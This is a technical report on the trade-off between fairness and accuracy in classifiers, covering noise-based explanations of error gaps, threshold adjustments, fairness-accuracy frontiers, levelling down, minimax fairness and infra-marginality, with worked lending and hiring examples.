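The first condition is needed because the argument compares fair classifiers with the best classifier, not the one currently in use. Suppose the employer relies on a badly trained model that is wrong about 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Its overall error is 35% and its gap is 30 points. Switching to the test lowers the error to 20% and the gap to 20 points. Even the equalized odds rule, with an error of 30%, makes fewer mistakes than the old model, although group A would be worse off.

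Similarly, in the census experiment, when Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank by 40%, and false positive and false negative rates both fell. They conclude that trading accuracy for fairness may be ill-advised when samples are small. But more data can also widen the gap, as it did for the lender who learned from small samples.

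Hardt and colleagues partly answer how close to optimal a model must be for fairness corrections made after training to work well. They prove that the best possible fair classifier can be built from η and the group alone. In practice one has only an estimated score, and they show that using it adds at most 2√2 · d to the loss, where d is the largest difference between the distributions of the score and η within any combination of group and true outcome. With a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is only about 0.03 if d is 0.01, but it is uninformative once d exceeds about 0.35. So correcting a nearly optimal model is sound, but the bound gives no such assurance for a poor one.

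The second condition matters too. If the employer found another test that was right for 90% of group B, the best rule would have a 10% error rate in both groups, and the conflict between fairness and accuracy would disappear. But such a test may not exist, or the employer may not be able to afford it.

Proposition 1 does not prove that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is inevitable in practice. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) are among the researchers who call the trade-off "inherent". In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, they estimate the lowest error achievable at each level of fairness, but only for a given data distribution, which already fixes the available features. Chen and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same mathematics, that people can often make a classifier fairer by investing in data instead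 of giving up accuracy.

Two groups can also differ in error without differing in noise. In the experiment on book reviews, the squared error was 0.136 higher for books by women than for books by men. When Chen and colleagues extrapolated the learning curves to unlimited data, the estimated noise was almost the same for both, at 0.0013 and 0.0011. If these estimates are right, Proposition 1 gives no reason to expect a trade-off between fairness and accuracy there. But such extrapolation is unreliable, as the paper's own simulation illustrates.

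### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists had been thinking about noisier tests since the 1970s. Edmund Phelps in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain in 1977, modelled employers who have no prejudice but see only an imperfect measure of each applicant's ability. Such an employer sensibly pulls each score towards the group's average, and pulls harder when the test is less reliable:

predicted ability = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

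If both groups average 50, an applicant who scores 70 has a predicted ability of 68 when the test's reliability is 0.9 and 64 when it is 0.7. Able people in the group with the noisier test therefore do worse than equally able people in the other group, and weak candidates do better. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Aigner and Cain pointed out that the two groups would still earn the same on average if employers paid people their predicted ability. The cause is the same as in Proposition 1, but the economists compared pay and predicted ability, while Chen and colleagues compare error rates.

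The 2018 paper followed directly from a debate about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that several fairness criteria cannot all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. In the 2016 first version of that paper, Chouldechova traced the tool's unequal false positive and false negative rates to this difference in reoffending rates, combined with scores that were unbiased in the usual psychometric sense.

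The conflict follows from the definitions. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that turn out correct, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group B of the employer's example, the share of suited applicants, p, is 0.5, and PPV and TPR are both 0.7, which gives a false positive rate of 0.30. In a group where 30% of applicants were suited, the same PPV and TPR would give a false positive rate of 0.13. If p differs between two groups, at least one of PPV, TPR and the false positive rate has to differ too, unless there are no false positives or no true positives.

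In a related result, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

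The employer's two groups have equal base rates, so this theorem doesn't rule out satisfying all three conditions. One way to do so, which Kleinberg and colleagues mention, is to give everyone the same score, here 0.5, but that doesn't help the employer tell who is suited. A better way is the reversal described earlier. After the employer reverses a quarter of group A's results, 70% of those with a positive result and 30% of those with a negative one are suited, in both groups. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 then meet all three conditions, but the overall error rises from 20% to 30%.

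The impossibility results are about fairness criteria that conflict with one another when base rates differ. Proposition 1 is instead about whether the most accurate classifier can meet a single criterion, and it applies even when base rates are equal. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this in their hospital data, where Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the model's error rates for them were very different. Some of that difference could be bias or variance, since this was a trained model.

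Before Chen, Johansson and Sontag, Corbett-Davies and colleagues had seen that equal base rates are not enough to make the best rule fair. They studied judges who must decide whom to detain before trial. In their model, detention is beneficial because it prevents violent crime, and each detention has a fixed cost. The best rule is then to detain everyone whose risk is above a single cut-off. Without ties this rule is unique, so any fair rule that differs from it gives up some public safety. They noted that this tension between fairness and safety typically persists even when two groups have the same average risk, and illustrated it with two invented populations. One population had more people at very high risk, so the single cut-off led to more detentions and more false positives in that population.

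Chen and colleagues added the phrase "without access to additional information". The distribution of risk depends on what an algorithm's designer chooses to measure. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated it as something the designer cannot change, because it reflects the population, but one of their own examples shows how much it can vary with that choice. In the example, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a judge detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. For Black defendants, the designer uses prior arrests and other information to separate risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, the designer ignores that information and gives everyone a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but the judge detains only Black defendants.

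## How much accuracy does further fairness cost?

For the employer, requiring equalized odds lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the loss is often much smaller with detailed scores instead of a pass or a fail. Proposition 1 doesn't give the size of the loss.

### Moving the thresholds

Suppose a lender wants demographic parity, and let p_a be group a's share of all applicants. Changing the decision about someone whose probability of repaying is η adds |2η − 1| expected mistakes. It also changes the group's approval rate, by more if the group is small. Closing the gap slightly by changing decisions in group a therefore raises the overall error rate by p_a × |2η − 1| per unit of gap closed, where η is the value at that group's threshold.

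If this price were lower in one group, the lender could save mistakes by changing more decisions there and fewer in the other group. Under the best rule, the price is therefore the same in both. Calling it t and solving for the threshold gives

threshold for group a = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t / (2p_a)

The factor 2a − 1 is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so one threshold rises while the other falls. (If group 0 has the higher approval rate, t is negative.)

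Menon and Williamson derived thresholds of this kind for partial as well as exact parity. Zeng and colleagues extended the result to any gap that is a linear function of the classifier's decisions, including gaps in approval rates, false negative rates and false positive rates. They also showed how to find t for any permitted gap. One corollary in their paper omits the 2 from the denominator above, but their main theorem includes it.

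For example, a lender might have two equally large groups of applicants, with η spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 0. If the lender ignores fairness, it approves everyone with η above 0.5, which is 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, and it classifies 71.25% of each group correctly. If it instead uses thresholds of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, it approves half of each group, which closes the 25-point gap in approval rates but lowers accuracy to 70%.

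The lender has changed its mind about one applicant in eight. All of them have an η within 0.1 of the old threshold, so each change adds only 0.1 expected mistakes on average, and 1/8 × 0.1 is 0.0125. Closing the gap in four equal steps looks like this:

| Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Gap in approval rates (points) | Accuracy | Cost of the step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 25 | 71.25% | – |
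| 0.525 | 0.475 | 18.75 | 71.17% | 0.08 |
| 0.550 | 0.450 | 12.5 | 70.94% | 0.23 |
| 0.575 | 0.425 | 6.25 | 70.55% | 0.39 |
| 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 70.00% | 0.55 |

The first small shifts in the thresholds reduce accuracy only slightly because they affect people about whom the lender was almost undecided. As the thresholds move further, the lender changes more decisions and loses more accuracy on each new one, so the total loss grows with the square of the shift. Halving the gap lowers accuracy by 0.31 points, a quarter of the loss from closing it.

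The loss in accuracy also depends on group sizes. If group 0 made up only 20% of the applicants, the best thresholds would be 0.54 and 0.34, and parity would lower accuracy by 0.8 points instead of 1.25. The smaller group's threshold moves more because each changed decision there closes more of the gap.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the fairness criterion. In this example the two groups already have the same total error, so requiring equal error rates doesn't reduce accuracy. Equal opportunity requires thresholds of about 0.56 and 0.43 for the two groups, which closes a 17-point gap in false negative rates and lowers accuracy by about 0.56 points.

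### When the first steps are not cheap

Menon and Williamson proved that, for gaps measured as differences, the loss in accuracy is a convex function of the gap, so each further equal reduction in the gap loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Zeng and colleagues proved the same for their wider class. This holds because a lender can choose at random between two rules and get the average of their errors and of their gaps. Halving a gap therefore loses at most half as much accuracy as closing it. Menon and Williamson caution that their proof doesn't cover the ratio of approval rates, the measure behind the "80% rule" in American employment regulation.

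But a convex curve can be a straight line, and the employer's trade-off between accuracy and fairness is one. Reversing an eighth of group A's results, instead of a quarter, halves the 20-point gap and raises the overall error from 20% to 25%, half the increase needed to close the gap completely. The first steps towards fairness sacrifice little accuracy only when there are borderline cases, and the employer has none. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with two invented distributions. Any trade-off is linear in the one where η jumps straight from 0 to 1, and curved in the one where η rises gradually.

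### Different base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity:

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates

If 60% of a group will repay and the lender approves 50%, the lender must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Parity requires the same approval rate for both groups. Whatever rate the lender picks, its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the difference between them, so the two groups' error rates must also add up to at least that difference. If the lender is allowed some gap in approval rates, this lower bound falls by the size of the gap.

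The bound applies to the total error, not the increase caused by fairness, and it can be very loose. In the example with evenly spread scores, the base rates are 60% and 40%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.2 under parity. They actually add up to 0.6, compared with 0.575 before the lender did anything about fairness.

The bound matters more when prediction is good. If the lender could predict repayment perfectly, parity would raise the overall error from zero to 10%, a far larger increase than the 1.25 points above. Better features can therefore increase the accuracy lost to demographic parity, so the advice of Chen and colleagues to improve the data suits error-based criteria much better.

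Zhao and Gordon also measured the trade-off on the Adult dataset, the American census data used in the 2018 paper's income experiment. In their version, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. They trained a neural network to predict income while training a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. The more weight they gave to making the second network's predictions inaccurate, the less information about sex the features should contain.

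| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.028 | 0.112 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 removed more than four-fifths of the gap in positive predictions and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It did little to reduce the gap in error rates, which Chen and colleagues study.

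In the last row, accuracy falls another 3.5 points while the gap barely shrinks, but most of that loss was avoidable. Predicting a low income for everyone satisfies parity perfectly and is wrong about 25% of the time. Applying that rule to a random one in eight people, and the weight-5 network to the rest, would also give a gap of 0.028, with an error of about 17.6% instead of 20.1%. The training method, not the data, caused those extra 2.5 points of error.

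### The limit and the shortfall

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate these two kinds of loss in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. Their fairness–accuracy frontier is the highest accuracy any classifier can reach at each permitted level of unfairness, for a given data distribution. For the employer, under equalized odds, the highest possible accuracy is 80% with no limit on the gap, 75% with a limit of 10 points and 70% with no gap allowed.

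Wang and colleagues call the limit set by the data "aleatoric discrimination" and measure it by the frontier. They call a classifier's shortfall from the frontier "epistemic discrimination", which comes from choices made during development and from not knowing the best fair rule. The terms come from research on uncertainty, where "aleatoric" refers to randomness in the world and "epistemic" to gaps in knowledge.

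The frontier extends the 2018 paper, which Wang and colleagues name as the closest earlier work on the sources of unfairness in the data. Chen and colleagues divide a gap into noise, bias and variance, but this doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by narrowing it. The frontier relates accuracy to fairness for several groups, outcomes and fairness criteria at once.

Aleatoric discrimination roughly corresponds to noise, and epistemic discrimination to bias and variance, but the match isn't exact. When the employer reverses a quarter of group A's results at random, the reversals count as added variance in the 2018 paper. Yet the resulting rule has zero epistemic discrimination, because Wang and colleagues compare each classifier with the most accurate rule that is equally fair, and this rule is on the frontier.

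Wang and colleagues compute the frontier by searching for the best table of prediction rates instead of searching through every possible classifier. The table lists how often people in each group with each true outcome receive each prediction. With two groups and two outcomes, it has eight entries, which determine both the accuracy and the gaps. The hard part is working out which tables are possible with the given features. For this they use a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is more informative than another. It applies because predictions are made from the features, so they can't carry more information about group and outcome than the features do.

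The theorem leads to infinitely many conditions that the table must satisfy. The algorithm adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one its current answer violates most. If it stops early, the estimated accuracy is too high. Existing fairness methods give estimates that are too low, because each produces an actual classifier, which can't beat the frontier. The true frontier therefore lies between the two estimates. Without Blackwell's conditions, the estimated limit was close to 100% accuracy at every level of fairness.

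Wang and colleagues compared five fairness methods with this limit on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a survey of American high school students. They measured unfairness by the largest gap in equalized odds. On Adult and COMPAS, the curves of the two leading methods came close to the estimated limit when they started from a nearly optimal classifier, and those methods remained effective when they started from an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing new methods on such datasets has diminishing returns, and that the frontier can guide data collection instead. (A later section covers what happens to the frontier when one group's data are incomplete.)

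This supports the advice of Chen and colleagues, but the experiments treated each dataset as the whole population, training on all of it and drawing the test cases from the same records. That removes sampling error, which is useful for checking the mathematics, but it also removes much of the variance a real lender faces. The same methods could fall further short on new applicants.

### Estimating the frontier in 2026

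Sharma and colleagues found a simpler way to estimate the frontier for two groups, two outcomes and a classifier that has access to the group. Their method needs only each person's group and "soft label" (the probability η or an estimate of it), not their features. They split the people into two sets at random. They use the first set to estimate the group sizes, which they need to calculate the thresholds for a chosen t. They use the second to estimate the error and the gap that those thresholds produce. They then search over t to trace the frontier.

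Sharma and colleagues tested their frontier estimate on simulated data with known probabilities, on CIFAR-10H, an image dataset whose soft labels are averages of people's labels, and on Adult, with soft labels from a logistic regression. Over five runs, the estimated frontier varied the least and had lower error than the curves of all competing methods except MIFPO, which often had lower error for demographic parity. They explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which might not be achievable by any classifier.

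They also found that many of the competing methods stayed well above the Bayes error even when the fairness requirement was too loose to constrain them. An analyst who compared such a method's error at its fairest setting with the Bayes error would blame fairness for errors the method also made under the loose requirement.

These estimates need care when the loss of accuracy is small. Their theorem requires about 860,000 people in the second set alone to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated error is within one percentage point of the truth. Adult has about 45,000 people, enough to guarantee only that the estimate is within four or five points, while Zhao and Gordon measured a loss of less than one point from closing most of the gap. Such guarantees cover the worst case, so the estimates are probably much closer to the truth.

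The soft labels are a bigger worry. If a logistic regression is overconfident, its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, so the estimated frontier understates the error and would lie below every competitor without being correct.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, address the more practical problem of how to move along the frontier after training. If new rules require a smaller gap, for example, a company that uses group thresholds only has to search for a new t. Methods that build fairness into training usually require retraining the model, but they often lose less accuracy.

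Sakata and Fukuchi try to combine the two. They prove that when a company loosens the permitted gap from zero, the accuracy it regains is the sum of |2η − 1| over the people whose predictions change back, divided by the total number of people. If many people's scores lie close to the thresholds of the fairest rule, even a slight loosening changes many predictions back. Their method therefore trains the model's internal features to move people's scores closer to those thresholds, then applies the usual group thresholds. On real datasets, it consistently lost less accuracy than thresholds alone and was competitive with methods that need retraining.

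Thresholds alone did worse, but this doesn't contradict the proof that they are optimal. The proof is about thresholds on the true η, and a company has only a model's estimate of it.

### Negligible costs in practice

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of cases:

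- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to visit all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to reach students likely to drop out, and the analysis selected 10,000 of about 300,000 in one region.
- The crowdfunding site DonorsChoose served as a hypothetical case, in which someone could help 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding targets.

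Rodolfa and colleagues measured performance by precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. Ordinary accuracy would have been a lenient test, because only 12% of people in the Kansas data returned to jail within a year, so a model that selected nobody would be 88% accurate.

They measured fairness by comparing true positive rates, so their goal was equal opportunity. Every unadjusted model had a substantial disparity. In Kansas, among people who would return to jail, white people were 50% more likely than others to be on the list. In El Salvador, the disparity between students who were old for their grade and other students reached 250%. To correct the disparities, they set a separate threshold for each group, as in the theory. They chose the thresholds using past data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to.

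The disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. For the Kansas list, one point is five people out of 500. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84), but their small size is better evidence that fairness required little loss of precision, since a small study can miss a real loss.

In a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, Ghani said of accuracy and fairness, "You actually can get both." *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* (2021) similarly concluded that developers can often make a trained model fairer without the expected loss of performance.

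### How both findings can be true

Proposition 1 and the identity behind it show that further fairness reduces accuracy when no optimal classifier is fair. Rodolfa and colleagues found that the loss was below about one point. The example with evenly spread scores is consistent with both results. If the lender in that example can approve exactly half of all applicants and has to equalise true positive rates, closing the 17-point gap lowers precision from 71.25% to about 70.7%, a loss that Rodolfa and colleagues would probably call negligible.

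Real models also start below the frontier. Their scores are imprecise, so two people on either side of a threshold may have the same risk, and swapping their decisions may not reduce accuracy. A badly trained model can become both fairer and more accurate, as when the employer replaced a poor model with the test.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two further explanations. One is that the lists were short. Among the highest scores, people just above and just below the cut-off are all fairly likely to have the outcome, so small shifts in the thresholds can equalise true positive rates. They expect fairness to reduce accuracy more where an organisation can help a larger share of people. But in the Kansas data, the fairness adjustment barely changed precision at any list length they tried, so their own test gives this explanation little support.

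Their other explanation is that the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. They would expect a larger initial disparity, and a greater loss of accuracy from removing it, if the features were much less informative about one group. The employer's test is an extreme case of this, and unequal noise is also the condition in Proposition 1. The four settings are therefore good evidence that fairness does not always require a large loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence about the cases that most concerned Chen and colleagues.

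## Who bears the loss, and should error rates be equal at all?

Suppose a hospital used the test from the two-group example to look for an illness. To satisfy equalized odds, it would reverse a quarter of group A's results at random. It would then miss 60 of that group's 200 ill patients instead of 20, and it would find no more ill patients in group B. Chen and colleagues were objecting to this kind of correction when they called randomised predictions unjustifiable in clinical work.

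Levelling down means reaching equality by making predictions worse for the better-served group without helping the other. Some fairness methods are worse still, because they lower performance for both groups.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven published fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, and compared accuracy for people whom annotators had labelled male with accuracy for everyone else. Relative to a similar network with no fairness correction, all seven methods lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lower accuracy.

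The table lists four of the seven methods, then Zietlow and colleagues' own method, which adds synthetic images. The figures are percentages averaged over the 13 attributes, without and with each method.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy, worse-served group | True positive rate, worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 12.5 → 3.8 | 90.1 → 87.9 | 61.3 → 52.3 |
| FairMixup | 8.0 → 3.6 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 72.9 → 44.3 |
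| Reweighting | 15.2 → 7.7 | 89.5 → 89.1 | 57.1 → 59.7 |
| Domain-independent training | 15.2 → 9.6 | 89.5 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 66.1 |
| Synthetic images | 12.5 → 14.3 | 90.1 → 90.4 | 61.3 → 59.8 |

FairMixup halved the gap, but the network became much worse at recognising the attributes in both groups. A network that never recognised anything would have no gap, so readers can learn little from a smaller gap unless they also see each group's rate.

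The results for reweighting and domain-independent training are better than they look in the accuracy column. Both methods raised the true positive rate of the worse-served group, the rate that equal opportunity concerns, and lost about half a point of accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues prefer to judge methods by the accuracy of the worst-served group, because a classifier can inflate its true positive rate by predicting positive too often. By that standard, only their own method helped. It raised that group's accuracy by just 0.2 points, while the gap in true positive rates widened.

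Their method had a larger effect when they also divided each group by whether the person had the attribute. With 160,000 training images and 32 attributes, overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. But the lowest accuracy among the four groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, so the people with the worst predictions did benefit.

### The case against levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down follows from how researchers usually define the problem. (Russell also worked on the CelebA study.) Demographic parity, for example, requires approval rates to be equal but allows them to be at any level. A designer who then maximizes accuracy will change the least certain decisions in both groups, approving more people in one and fewer in the other.

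The lender with evenly spread scores did this when it lowered group 0's threshold to 0.4 and raised group 1's to 0.6. The people it newly refused in group 1 lost their loans, which didn't help group 0 unless the lender was short of money. It could instead have left group 1 alone and lowered group 0's threshold to 0.3, which would approve 62.5% of both groups but reduce accuracy by 2.5 points instead of 1.25.

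Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints" to encourage the second kind of solution. A designer sets a minimum rate that every group must reach, such as a true positive rate, and lowers one group's rate only if that is necessary to raise another's. On the Adult census data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to the men's level without changing the men's. They acknowledge that this approach usually loses more accuracy than ordinary parity does for the same degree of equality.

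Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. The hospital can reclassify the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which finds more cancers but also sends more healthy people for checks. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients. They accept the reclassification but reject missing more cancers to close the gap.

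Philosophers have a similar objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself. It is hard to see how an outcome can be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians avoid the objection because they value welfare as well as equality. Courts have sometimes been more tolerant of levelling down. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them.

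The objection is weaker when the amount to share out is fixed. If the employer has exactly 400 jobs, every refusal in group A opens a place for someone in group B. To equalise false negative rates, it would hire 167 people from group A who passed the test, all 200 from group B who passed, and 33 from group B who failed. The number of suited people hired from group B would rise from 140 to 150, while group A's would fall from 180 to 150. Group A's loss is three times group B's gain, but group B does gain. Correct diagnoses aren't limited in this way, because giving one patient a worse prediction doesn't free up a better one for someone else.

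### Minimax fairness

Minimax fairness drops the requirement of equality and asks for the lowest possible error in the worst-served group:

choose h to minimise max(error in group 0, error in group 1)

For the two-group test, the lowest possible worst-group error is 30%. The employer can reach it either by following the test or by reversing a quarter of group A's results, so the minimax rule alone doesn't exclude levelling down.

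In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) add the missing condition by allowing a classifier only if no other is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Under this condition, the employer keeps the original test and its 20-point gap. Citing the 2018 paper, they accept that a gap can remain even at the optimum.

A classifier that can use group membership can apply the most accurate rule to each group, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is already minimax. The minimax criterion matters more when groups have to share a rule. Suppose a medical test detects 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people in every group. A small group makes up a tenth of all patients, and half its members are ill. In the large group, a tenth are ill.

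| Rule | Error, small group | Error, large group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Follow the test | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Follow the test only in the small group | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If the hospital can't use group membership, the most accurate rule is to call everyone healthy, while the fairest rule by the minimax standard is the test. If it can, the last rule is best for both accuracy and minimax fairness. But it misses every ill person in the large group, because a missed illness and a false alarm count as equally bad. Minimax fairness protects the worst-served group only against the kind of error someone chose to measure.

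Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find minimax models by repeatedly training a model and then giving more weight to the groups with the most errors. Their final classifier picks at random among all the models trained along the way, so the ethical objection to randomised predictions applies to it too. Martinez and colleagues also adjust the weights step by step, but they end with a single model.

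Diana and colleagues compared minimax fairness with equal errors on two datasets. When they predicted bicycle hire in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups, requiring equal errors raised the errors for autumn and winter and didn't change those for spring and summer. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, the minimax model's error was about 0.325 in the worst-served group and as low as 0.295 in others. The equal-error model had an error between 0.38 and 0.39 in every group.

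The COMPAS result probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by equalising error rates. Diana and colleagues point out that one can equalise them by taking the minimax model and adding mistakes for the groups with lower error. That should give every group an error rate of about 0.325, so much of the remaining difference seems to come from the training method they used for comparison.

Minimax fairness can also greatly reduce overall accuracy. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the same kind of hospital notes that Chen and colleagues used. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, because an ordinary model performed poorly on patients who died.

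| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy, worst-served group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax step lowered average accuracy by 13 points but produced a large gain for the worst-served group. The equalising step lowered the average by almost four more points with no gain for that group. Some of the minimax gain is only a change in the balance between types of error, since accuracy among patients who died is the share of deaths that the model predicted.

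In other cases, minimax training makes little difference. On the Adult data, Martinez and colleagues' simplest minimax model raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0% and left an 11-point accuracy gap between men and women. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, also reports cases where ordinary training is already minimax optimal and minimax training gives indistinguishable results.

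### Equal treatment with unequal error rates

So far, this report has treated the gap in error rates as worth reducing if the tradeoffs are acceptable. Another argument is that the gap may not be a sign of unfairness.

Suppose that in both groups, people with a good credit record have a 90% chance of repaying and people with a poor one have a 15% chance. The lender approves everyone with a good record. The groups differ only in that 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have good records.

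| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay | 60% | 37.5% |
| Total error | 0.12 | 0.135 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.05 |

People with the same record have the same chance of repaying and get the same decision. Yet a creditworthy applicant in group 1 is almost three times as likely to be refused as one in the other group, because a larger share of group 1's creditworthy people have poor records.

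This is the problem of infra-marginality, which Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have used to argue against equal error rates as a goal. A lender's standard is the threshold it applies to people at the margin. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of that threshold, including people far from it, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group. Two groups can therefore have different error rates under the same standard, and equal error rates can hide different standards.

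Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, extend this argument to six ways groups can differ. A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group. The paper shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness even when the data are representative and the model is the best possible.

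The lender's situation is an example of covariate shift, in which the features are distributed differently in the two groups but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome. Knowing someone's group then adds nothing to the prediction, but the best model still generally has unequal error rates.

Under label shift, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in both groups. The medical test above is an example, since illness is more common in the small group but ill people get the same results in both. Any model that ignores group membership then has the same false positive rate in both groups and the same false negative rate in both, however accurate it is. Even a model that calls everyone healthy satisfies equalized odds, with a false negative rate of 100% in each group. If the hospital uses group membership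 to make fewer mistakes, the groups' error rates can differ. The most accurate rule misses 20% of ill people in the small group and all of them in the large one.

Optimal prediction guarantees equalized odds in only one of the six cases, label shift with a group-blind model. In the others, error rates could be equal only by coincidence. Even under label shift, optimal prediction does not guarantee equality on every measure. For example, a positive test is right 80% of the time in the small group and 31% of the time in the large one.

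### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted evaluation to the usual comparison between groups. The analyst picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as the credit record, and reweights the whole population to match one group's distribution of it. The remaining difference is

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

If the lender's two groups are equally large, the false negative rate is 0.17 overall and 0.28 in group 1. Reweighting the population so that only 30% have good records raises the overall rate to 0.28, so T is zero and the mix of records explains the difference.

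For the lender in the first example, however, whose credit records were less informative about group 1, reweighting by record changes nothing because both groups already have the same mix of records. Group 1's false negative rate is 0.25 and the population's is 0.175, so the gap is still 0.075. The two lenders have similar gaps, but only the first lender's suggests that the record means something different in each group.

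Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each setting. The results generally matched their predictions. For example, for group-blind models, reweighting by the features explained the differences in performance only under covariate shift, or when the features almost revealed the group.

They then used census survey data from California, divided into six racial and ethnic groups, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 and, in a separate task, whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between the other features and insurance coverage differed between groups.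 But nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the results illustrate the method and can't confirm its explanations.

The method can also fail to detect a bad model. If a lender approved everyone with a poor record and refused everyone with a good one, people with the same record would still get the same decision, so T would be zero under covariate shift. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this. Their theory mainly concerns optimal models, and they leave separating poor fit from unavoidable error to future work. They also assume that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, though they say no one should take this for granted.

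### What accepting a gap can hide

A statistical explanation of a gap doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for it. A model's features result from earlier decisions about what to measure and whose needs to consider. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities and so delayed their treatment for COVID-19. A model trained on those readings could be Bayes-optimal and still make errors because the device worked less well for some patients.

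Weighted evaluation can miss this kind of neglect. If the analyst reweights the first lender's population by its risk scores instead of its credit records, T falls to zero, because each score is an accurate probability. This shows that the lender uses its information correctly, but leaves open whether it should have collected better information about group 1.

Requiring equal error rates also gives organisations a stronger incentive to improve their predictions. Under equalized odds, the employer's overall error is 30%, and a new test that was right for 90% of group B would reduce it to 10%. Without the requirement, the error starts at 20%, and the same test would also bring it to 10%. The requirement doubles the reduction from 10 points to 20 because group A's predictions can improve as soon as group B's do.

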